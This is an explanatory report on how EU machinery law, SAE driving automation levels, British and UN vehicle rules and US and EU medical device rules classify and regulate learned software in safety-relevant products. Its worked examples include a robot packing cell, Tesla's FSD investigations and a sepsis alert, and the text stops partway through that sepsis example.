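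Unlike saws, safety systems that learn have almost no accident record. At the April 2025 meeting, a representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC said that machines with AI-based safety systems do not seem to be common. Legislators themselves wrote the two categories for learning systems into Part A, for the reasons given in Recital 54, without waiting for injuries.

The Article 6 condition for strict listing that best fits these systems is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". An engineer can estimate how often a hand comes near a saw blade and what happens if it touches the blade, but there is no established method for making a similar estimate for the camera in a particular factory. Because this condition depends on what assessors know as well as what the machine does, the Commission could move learning systems to Part B if test methods improve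 and standards appear, even if the systems themselves stay the same.

Better accident data may not come quickly. According to the April 2026 minutes of the European Commission's expert group, a contractor studying accidents for the Commission found that national records were inconsistent and contained few details. The study concentrates on workplace accidents because the European database that includes other injuries had an incompatible structure. Industry and member states also wanted to know whether the machine had been at fault in each accident.

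### Extra duties in Annex III

Annex III adds several duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. This description is broader than the one in Annex I because it isn't limited to machine learning or safety functions. A learned controller that only guides the arm could trigger some of these duties, even though no notified body has to examine it. The dispute over frozen models also affects Annex III, which uses the same undefined phrase.

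The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Engineers can already limit movement, for example with a separate controller that cuts the power when a joint passes a set angle, whatever command the learned software sends. The task is harder to enforce because an arm can pack the wrong object without leaving its permitted space.

The Machinery Regulation requires machines to record data on the safety-related decision-making of software that performs a safety function. The data must remain available for a year, solely to show compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not specify how detailed the record must be. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second around the clock produces about 630 million a year, or 63 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each. Saving pictures only when the arm stops would leave out the most important ones,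 in which the camera missed someone and the arm kept moving. A more useful design would keep a short record of every classification and also save images when another sensor detects a problem, an emergency stop is triggered or a worker reports a problem.

The Regulation also requires that people be able to correct the machine "at all times" to keep it safe. A technician can correct the light curtain by replacing a receiver or moving the frame, but nobody can open the network and repair its rule for winter coats. The manufacturer can retrain the network, which may introduce new errors elsewhere, and the factory can slow the arm or fence it in while it waits for the new version. The Regulation leaves open whether such a temporary measure counts as correction.

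Where relevant, the machine must also respond suitably to people and communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. A robot arm might light up the area it is about to enter. This signal helps people keep out of the way, but it does not help them judge the software because it does not explain why the network detected no person.

A separate rule applies to all safety software, whether or not it uses machine learning. Machines must log each version uploaded after sale and keep that record available for five years after the upload. An investigator could therefore identify the version running during an accident three years earlier, but the record of what the software detected that day may be gone.

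### Mobile machines without a driver

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation defines mobile machinery as autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. A warehouse truck that follows a painted line and stops when a laser scanner detects an obstacle fits this definition even if its software uses no machine learning. The truck must meet the requirements for autonomous machines, but it has no self-evolving behaviour that would put it in Part A of Annex I.

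The truck must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The manufacturer determines from its risk assessment whether the truck needs both. The instructions must describe the areas where the truck may travel and work, and its danger zones.

Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function, through which a person receives information and alerts from a distance. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. Annex III also requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself when a supervisor gives an order. For example, if a supervisor restarts a truck with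 someone in front of it, the control system must still prevent the truck from driving into them.

The definition describes supervision as "non permanent", yet the machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. These two provisions are compatible if the link and its alerts must stay on but the supervisor need not watch continuously. The Regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. If each of 30 trucks raises one alert an hour, the supervisor has an average of two minutes to understand and resolve each alert, and alerts tend to cluster when a shared network fails. The Commission's editorial group was still finalising its notes on these machines in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions.

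### What the technical standards cover

Engineers commonly use ISO 13849-1 to judge whether the parts of a control system that protect people are reliable enough. It grades them from performance level a to e by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common choice for the safety functions of robots, requires a probability below one in a million per hour. These calculations account for relays, sensors and processors that break, but not for a neural network that runs exactly as built and still fails to recognise a crouching worker.

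The same target would be hard to meet for recognition errors. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, the camera could miss no more than one approach in 10 million to keep misses below one in a million per hour. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. Taking several pictures of each approach would help less than if the errors were independent, because a coat that confuses the network in one picture will probably confuse it in the next.

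ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part on the robot and another on the complete application or cell, and it incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. Some of these robots limit their speed and force so that contact does not injure anyone, which reduces the need for the software to recognise people. Manufacturers can also make recognition easier. The European Trade Union Institute told the Commission's expert group that some protective devices work only if workers wear special "detectable" clothing. This makes workers partly responsible for being detected, and a visitor without the clothing may have no protection.

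Technical reports cover learned software itself, but they describe methods and set no requirements. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, as a first attempt to address machine learning in machinery, and says its contents also appear in the draft revision of EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, considers how far existing safety methods can handle an AI technology and how that technology is connected to the safety function. It therefore treats a network that decides when to stop the arm differently from one whose errors cannot affect the safety controls.

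Neither report gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of compliance. In January 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for harmonised standards that cover AI-based safety functions and build on standards written for the AI Act. Three months later, the CEN and CENELEC representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. Meanwhile, the standards bodies were reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for use under the Regulation. The Commission plans to restrict the legal effect of these standards where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety, so a manufacturer cannot assume that an old robot standard covers the camera's software.

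### Moving machinery to Section B of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act originally listed machinery law in Section A of its Annex I, so high-risk AI in machines would have had to meet the requirements of both laws. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery law to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Act still determines whether an AI system in a machine is high-risk, using its own definition of a safety component. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) propose one method of classification for all the product laws in Annex I.

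The Commission must add these requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to products that remain in Section A. A robot cell sold in 2027 must therefore meet the machinery duties described above, but not yet these additional ones.

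The main argument for the move is that the two laws overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the example of a vision system that detects humans, which both laws could have covered. At the expert group's April 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether manufacturers would need one notified body for the machine and another for its AI, and the Commission had no definite answer. The notified bodies later worked out a way for a machinery body to check the AI requirements without full designation under the AI Act, provided it met some of that Act's conditions. A single set of requirements in machinery law should be easier to follow, particularly for small firms, which make up about 98% of the sector, according to Recital 27 of the Machinery Regulation.

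The move also has drawbacks. Manufacturers do not yet know the exact requirements they must design for, and the EU institutions postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because standards were late. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but this helps only as those become available. The European Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Rules may also diverge between sectors. Lifts remain in Section A, so the rules for a person detector in a lift door could be worded differently from those for the same detector in a robot cell, although the amending law requires a consistent level of protection.

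The rules also leave a gap for the factory that uses the machine. Article 26 of the AI Act gives duties to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning oversight to competent people. That article does not apply to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a Section B product, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law. But the protection the robot provides depends partly on someone noticing that the camera has started to miss people, and the new machinery rules address the manufacturer much more than the employer. The deadline problem will end once the Commission adopts good delegated acts, but this gap could remain.

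### Two cameras in one robot cell

Suppose a company buys a robot arm and builds a packing cell on an open factory floor. One camera uses a neural network, which the company trained itself and which stays fixed after training, to detect people and trigger a safe stop. A second camera finds the best place to grip each item, which raises the picking speed from 600 to 800 items an hour.

The finished cell is machinery and the company is its manufacturer. The stop camera performs a safety function, because its failure increases the risk that the arm hits someone. If frozen models count as self-evolving, the camera system is in Part A and a notified body must examine it. Otherwise, the cell is probably unlisted and the company can assess everything itself. The company has to show that the stop works in both cases.

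The picking camera does not serve a protective measure, so it belongs in neither part of Annex I, even if its network is much larger and learns continuously. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act similarly provides that functions intended solely for performance optimisation are not safety functions. A camera error could still cause a bad grip that drops a heavy item on someone's foot, and the ordinary rules on falling objects require the manufacturer to prevent that. If the network is self-evolving, the cell must also keep the arm within its defined task and movement space, whatever grip the software proposes.

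The classification changes if the company starts using the picking camera to slow the arm whenever a hand appears in the bin. The camera and network are the same, but people now rely on them for protection. An assessor should trace every signal that can stop, slow or restart the arm, rather than rely on component names. If picking and person detection share a network, the assessor also needs evidence that an update to improve picking cannot make person detection worse.

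The company could instead install a conventional laser scanner for the safe stop and use the person-detecting camera only to slow the arm early, so that the scanner has to stop it less often. If the risk assessment relies on the scanner alone, the learned software is arguably no longer part of the safety function. This is often good engineering, because people are then protected by a device with known failure modes. However, a camera might see a worker approaching from behind a pallet before the scanner can, and a manufacturer may need a notified body only if it claims this benefit in its risk assessment, which can discourage a useful safeguard.

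## Assigning a driving automation level

Automation in cars is usually classified by how much of the driving the human does. Carmakers use six numbered levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued the document in 2014 and wrote the current edition, published in April 2021, with ISO.

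The levels describe who performs the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to events and signalling to others, all in real time. The task does not include choosing the destination or route, so a navigation system does not raise a car's level, even if it makes those decisions for the driver.

### Five questions about a feature

A manufacturer works through five questions and stops at the first answer that settles the level.

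| Question | Deciding answer | Level | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis? | No | 0 | Drives |
| Does it control both at once? | No | 1 | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that matters? | No | 2 | Watches the road and supervises |
| Does it handle its own fallback? | No | 3 | Need not watch the road, but takes over on request |
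| Does it work only in a limited domain? | Yes | 4 | Rides as a passenger |
| The same question | No | 5 | Rides as a passenger |

Fallback is the response required when the system fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the feature to handle, such as motorways in dry weather. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat or at a remote station is responsible for the fallback and must notice a request to take over or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. The feature keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but SAE International gives no exact number. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in five seconds.

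A feature reaches Level 4 only if it can always handle the fallback itself. A feature that can pull over onto a clear hard shoulder but needs a person where there is no shoulder is Level 3. SAE International does not allow fractional levels, so the manufacturer cannot call it Level 3.5. The term "Level 2+", common in the industry's brochures, has no meaning under J3016.

A Level 5 feature must be able to drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. It may still stop and wait during a white-out snowstorm or a flood, since a human driver would have to do the same.

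Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, although it applies the brakes without driver input. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, although it can hold a speed for hours. Both fail the first question because their work is not "sustained". SAE International counts a feature's work as sustained only if the feature responds to outside events, such as a slower car ahead, and also keeps working between them. Emergency braking stops working after it responds to an event. Ordinary cruise control works between events but does not slow down for a car ahead. Adaptive cruise control does both, so it is at Level 1.

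An emergency brake that recognises pedestrians with a neural network is therefore at the same level as a 1960s car with no electronics. Similar software in a packing cell might need examination by a notified body. SAE International's reasoning suits its purpose, because a brake that intervenes for one second does not change what the driver must do for the rest of the journey. But the level is a poor guide to how much a car's safety depends on learned software.

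### One car, several levels

A driving automation level applies to a feature while it is in use, so one car can have features at different levels. SAE International's example is a car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The four may share cameras, processors and much of their code. To establish what the driver should have been doing before a crash, an investigator has to find out which feature was on, not just which levels the car offers.

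A higher level does not mean better technology. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks where nothing can get in the way. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and rain needs far more capable software. SAE International acknowledges that the scale combines two separate things for simplicity, the division of roles and the difficulty of the domain. A full description therefore needs both the level and the domain, but advertisements and laws often mention only the level.

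### The same software at two levels

SAE International describes the levels in J3016 as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". J3016 sets no requirements, and failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not in itself make a feature unsafe.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on the roles it intends the user and the system to have. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively identify the level. Poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle stays at Level 5, and someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still officially has the role of being ready to take over.

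One example is a feature that steers, keeps its distance and changes lanes on motorways, and whose manufacturer instructs drivers in the owner's manual to watch the road at all times. It passes the first two questions because it controls both steering and speed. It fails the third because the manufacturer relies on the driver to catch the few things on the road that the software does not detect, so the feature is at Level 2.

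Another company sells identical software in an identical car, so a test engineer could not tell the two cars apart without their manuals. This company's manual tells drivers that they may look away until the car alerts them to take over. The company relies on the software alone to monitor the road, so the answer to the third question becomes yes. The answer to the fourth is no, which puts the feature at Level 3.

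The different promises can greatly affect safety. Suppose the software fails to detect a stationary vehicle once every 50,000 kilometres, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 such failures. If every uncaught failure causes a crash, the supervised car crashes once every 5 million kilometres. The unsupervised car crashes once every 50,000 kilometres, because its software cannot request help with a vehicle it has not detected. Real drivers may catch far fewer failures.

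A manufacturer can more easily assign a level that is too low than one that is too high. Engineers design a Level 3 feature to detect the limits of its domain, not operate outside them and alert the driver in time to take over. If the software does none of this, the promise that drivers may look away is false. A manufacturer can still sell software that does all of it as Level 2, because the criteria for each level are minimum capabilities. SAE International describes Level 2 features as capable of only limited detection and response, but every real system misses something, so a cautious or calculating manufacturer can still easily choose Level 2.

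Design intent in J3016 resembles intended purpose in EU product law, except that sales material does not count. The design and the user instructions determine the roles, so a misleading advertisement does not change the level.

### When laws borrow the levels

When a law attaches duties to an automation level, a manufacturer that chooses the level also chooses its own duties. California's rules on testing autonomous vehicles have applied to features at Levels 3, 4 and 5, and have required companies to have a permit, trained test drivers and a system for reporting problems. In 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was at Level 2, so customers could try it on public roads without any of these requirements being met.

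J3016 prohibits one version of this practice. A feature that a company intends to work at Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Tesla's critics can point out that the company has for years promised owners a version that needs no supervision. Tesla can reply that the supervised version is a finished product, sold with matching instructions, and that any later version will be a new feature. Both readings are plausible, and J3016 has no procedure for deciding between what a company tells regulators and what it promises customers.

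US crash reporting also depends on the levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) or "Level 2 ADAS". ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, a term SAE International considers too imprecise for its own definitions. The requirement does not cover a crash in which only adaptive cruise control was on, however advanced the software.

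A standard's definitions can also change after a law adopts them. J3016 defines a category of vehicles designed to make all their trips without a driver on board. Earlier editions limited this category to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows Level 3 if a person elsewhere can take over remotely. A law that copied the old definition may therefore cover different vehicles from one that refers to "the current edition."

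### Tesla's supervised system

Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it investigates possible defects afterwards. In December 2023, after one such investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot, its older assistance system. Two later investigations of FSD show that a Level 2 label resolves few questions about a system.

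One NHTSA case, opened in October 2025, concerns broken traffic laws and covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The document that opened it, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD drove into an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the fault was repeatable. Other drivers reported that FSD had steered into lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

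NHTSA records that Tesla describes FSD as a Level 2 system that needs a fully attentive driver. The agency does not dispute the label, but asks whether sudden manoeuvres by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision". If two cars approach each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 28 metres every second. If a driver needs two seconds to understand an unexpected lane change, the gap shrinks by 56 metres in that time, even if the driver was watching the road throughout. A feature is still at Level 2 even when the manufacturer assigns supervision to someone who has no realistic chance of doing it.

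The other investigation is about poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 with four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. By then the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Six more incidents were under review.

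In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD warned about its cameras either immediately before the impact or not at all. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which NHTSA sent to Tesla in July, uses J3016's definitions of the dynamic driving task and of detecting and responding to events. It also raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know they were responsible for intervening. J3016 would still count them as drivers, because the level depends on the role the manufacturer gave them, not on whether they understood it.

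These figures do not show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than an unassisted driver. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars could be many or few, depending on how far the cars drove with the system on, and the July letter asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office adds that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data connection.

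The public can check even less. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3 cars that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirmed that a driver assistance system was on, but the published versions hide the account of the crash, the software version and whether the car was in its intended operating area. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from the same federal records. A system can be on without causing the crash, and with so much hidden, outsiders can rarely tell whether it did.

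Tesla now also runs cars that have no driver to supervise them. In September 2026 it put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of how Tesla had certified about 1,000 of these vehicles. The agency will consider, among other things, how far Tesla relied on treating some federal standards as inapplicable. The Cybercab's design intent is much harder to dispute because a passenger cannot steer it.

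A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis, some of them Model Y cars, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four incidents and no crashes. If an owner's Model Y speeds under FSD (Supervised), the owner is responsible as the driver. A Robotaxi passenger is not the driver when the automated driving system is on, so responsibility has to lie with a company.

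### What the name promises

SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver, cars whose driver is doing nothing, and cars that automate any part of driving. It also rejects "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow their programming and their users' commands, so they are not self-governing.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would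 avoid the suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

The case did not change the system's level or software. It addressed a gap in J3016, which does not stop a company from telling regulators that a driver must supervise a feature while telling buyers, through the name, that the car drives itself. Consumer law is probably a better remedy than a revised scale, but it is slow. More than three years passed between the accusation and the finding.

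### Critics of the levels

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that people mistake the levels for a measure of safety. He also objects to what he calls the Level 2 loophole, through which a company can test immature automated driving on public roads by naming the customer as the driver. J3016 does not require a Level 2 car to check that its driver is paying attention. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed that legislators instead use four legal categories: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. The testing category would have covered the early versions of Tesla's FSD if a regulator, rather than Tesla, had decided what counted as a test.

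Other critics object to the numbers themselves. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued that the scale encourages people to imagine steady progress towards a car that can go anywhere, and hides how much automated cars depend on roads, rules and other people. Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, has suggested plainer descriptions for consumers, such as "eyes-on" and "eyes-off". These describe the driver's task more directly than "Level 2", although "eyes-off" leaves out how quickly the driver must be able to take over.

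SAE International answers some of this in J3016, where it explains that the levels name categories without ranking them or judging performance, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It has also revised the document, and reports that a working group with members from nine countries addressed common concerns about earlier editions. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes. Despite the word "Constitution" in that title, SAE International describes J3016 as technical rather than legal.

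The reply is fair as far as J3016 itself is concerned. The label "Level 2" is useful to engineers because it indicates what the manufacturer expects of the driver. Legislators are mostly to blame for using a shared vocabulary as a legal test. But numbers from 0 to 5 look like a ranking, and many people will read them as one despite a disclaimer on page 36.

### The British test

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE levels. Its self-driving test keeps their criterion of design intent, since the manufacturer must intend a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously, but the vehicle must also be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The government decides whether a vehicle passes the test.

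The motorway feature that requires the driver to watch the road fails the first part, and the driver remains responsible as in any other car. The version that lets the driver look away passes the first part, but the manufacturer must still convince the government that it is safe enough. If it cannot, the government will not authorise the feature, and the driver remains responsible even if the manufacturer promises otherwise in the manual.

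Once the government has authorised a feature, the Act makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. Some features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who must take over when the vehicle signals. That person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured. This role is similar to the user's role at Level 3. If a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

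"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must define what is acceptable in a statement of safety principles, aiming for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That target is sensible but difficult to test. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Cars using a feature would have to travel about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the feature has a lower death rate, and an update might change the software long before then.

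### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted regulations for automated driving systems. To show that a system is safe, a manufacturer must present a safety case rather than mileage alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, the processes it uses to find hazards, test software and watch for problems after sale. A weak safety case can look convincing on paper, so authorities need engineers who can challenge it.

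The regulations apply to systems that perform the entire dynamic driving task, which corresponds to SAE Levels 3 to 5. The drafting groups organised their work around functions and user roles instead of SAE's numbers. A system may rely on a user who takes over when asked, or it may have to operate without one, and the manufacturer must show that the arrangement works.

Supervised features come under the earlier UN Regulation 171, which leaves the driver responsible. The Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) under that regulation in April 2026, but the Dutch authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, as Popa reports. The British and UN rules thus divide features where J3016 divides Level 2 from Level 3, at the point where a person no longer has to watch the road. A manufacturer can still avoid the stricter rules by requiring supervision. Before telling drivers they may look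 away, it must convince an authority that the software can drive without their supervision.

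## Classifying medical software and devices

Doctors are often expected to catch mistakes made by medical software, and US law exempts some of this software from regulation if the doctor can check the basis of its advice. The exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals decide how to diagnose or treat a patient. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

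The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Before selling a moderately risky device, a manufacturer usually has to show the agency that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Exempt software is not a device, so its maker can sell it without FDA review.

### The four US criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the agency's current reading of the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

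1. its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals;
2. it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline;
3. it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
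4. it enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion depends on the type of input. Software that reads a radiologist's written report may meet it, but software that analyses the scan itself does not, however simple its method. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while repeated readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern.

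The third criterion excludes anything made for patients or their carers. An app that gives diabetic patients their insulin dose is a device even if it shows every step of the calculation.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its method, the data behind the method and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag gaps in the individual patient's data, such as a missing test. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but leaves out the reports and the matching studies, so it is a device.

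Software that uses a neural network can still qualify for the exemption. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor gets too little information about the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that most influenced the advice. The developer could supply much of this information without changing the program. The exemption is a useful incentive to do so, although a busy doctor may never read the documents that qualified the program for it.

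### What changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, so a program that named a single drug was a device even if only one drug suited the patient. The agency still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion, but since January 2026 it has chosen not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

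Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) presents it as allowing software with a single recommendation to count as a non-device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and is only declining to enforce it. Covington's reading fits the text better. The difference matters to developers because the agency could resume enforcement without any change in the law. The guidance does not explain how to decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate".

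The FDA now applies the same tolerance to some risk scores, such as software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency still regulates the software if it predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

In 2022 the FDA excluded urgent decisions under the third criterion, an exclusion that critics said had no basis in the statute. It now excludes them under the fourth, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The National Law Review reported that a reference to urgency remained under the third criterion, perhaps by mistake, and the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to correct this. The practical result is much the same, and the agency has still not defined "time-critical".

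The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Evidence from clinicians would better support a rule that covers so much of hospital medicine, though the article's age does not show that the effect has gone away. The FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which might have produced such evidence. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for changes of this size.

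### The international grid and EU Rule 11

The EU has no comparable exemption for software that a doctor can check. Software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a device, and Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, determines its class. Manufacturers can assess most class I software themselves, but need a notified body for classes IIa, IIb and III.

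Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

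Legislators modelled Rule 11 on a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories by the significance of the information it provides and the seriousness of the patient's condition. The table shows these categories and the EU classes matched to them by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member state representatives.

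| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (IIb) | II (IIa) |
| Serious | III (IIb) | II (IIa) | I (IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (IIa) | I (IIa) | I (IIa) |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use its output for immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency or finding early signs of disease. It "informs" if it lists options or gathers information without prompting immediate or near-term action. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. It is serious if users normally have time to notice a wrong recommendation before such harm occurs.

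Six of the nine cells lead to class IIa, including all three that the IMDRF considers low impact. A program that ranks chemotherapy options may therefore need no FDA review, but a notified body has to assess it in the EU. The coordination group put such a program in class IIa in a May 2025 draft of its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). It published the final version that June.

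The draft also shows that the class depends heavily on the intended purpose. An app that calculates fertile days is in class I if its maker sells it to help people conceive. Software for contraception is in class IIb, even if it calculates the same days. The difference is reasonable, because an error in contraception software can lead to an unwanted pregnancy, while an error in the other app means a missed chance to conceive.

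Seriousness is harder to apply consistently. The IMDRF assigns category II, which corresponds to class IIa, to software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat. The coordination group's draft assigns class IIb to a phone app that detects abnormal heartbeats and alerts a physician. For the insulin app, the IMDRF assumes treatment is not normally time-critical, while the FDA says the app supports time-critical decisions. The IMDRF's rules also treat a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, so the insulin app belongs in category II only if a professional is involved.

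### A sepsis alarm under both systems

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Suppose a hospital supplier sells software that checks patients' records and alerts a doctor when sepsis seems likely. The first version uses qSOFA, a published score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The software sounds an alarm at two points, and a doctor can recompute the score in seconds. The second version is a neural network that combines 60 items from the record and sounds an alarm when the estimated probability of sepsis passes a threshold.

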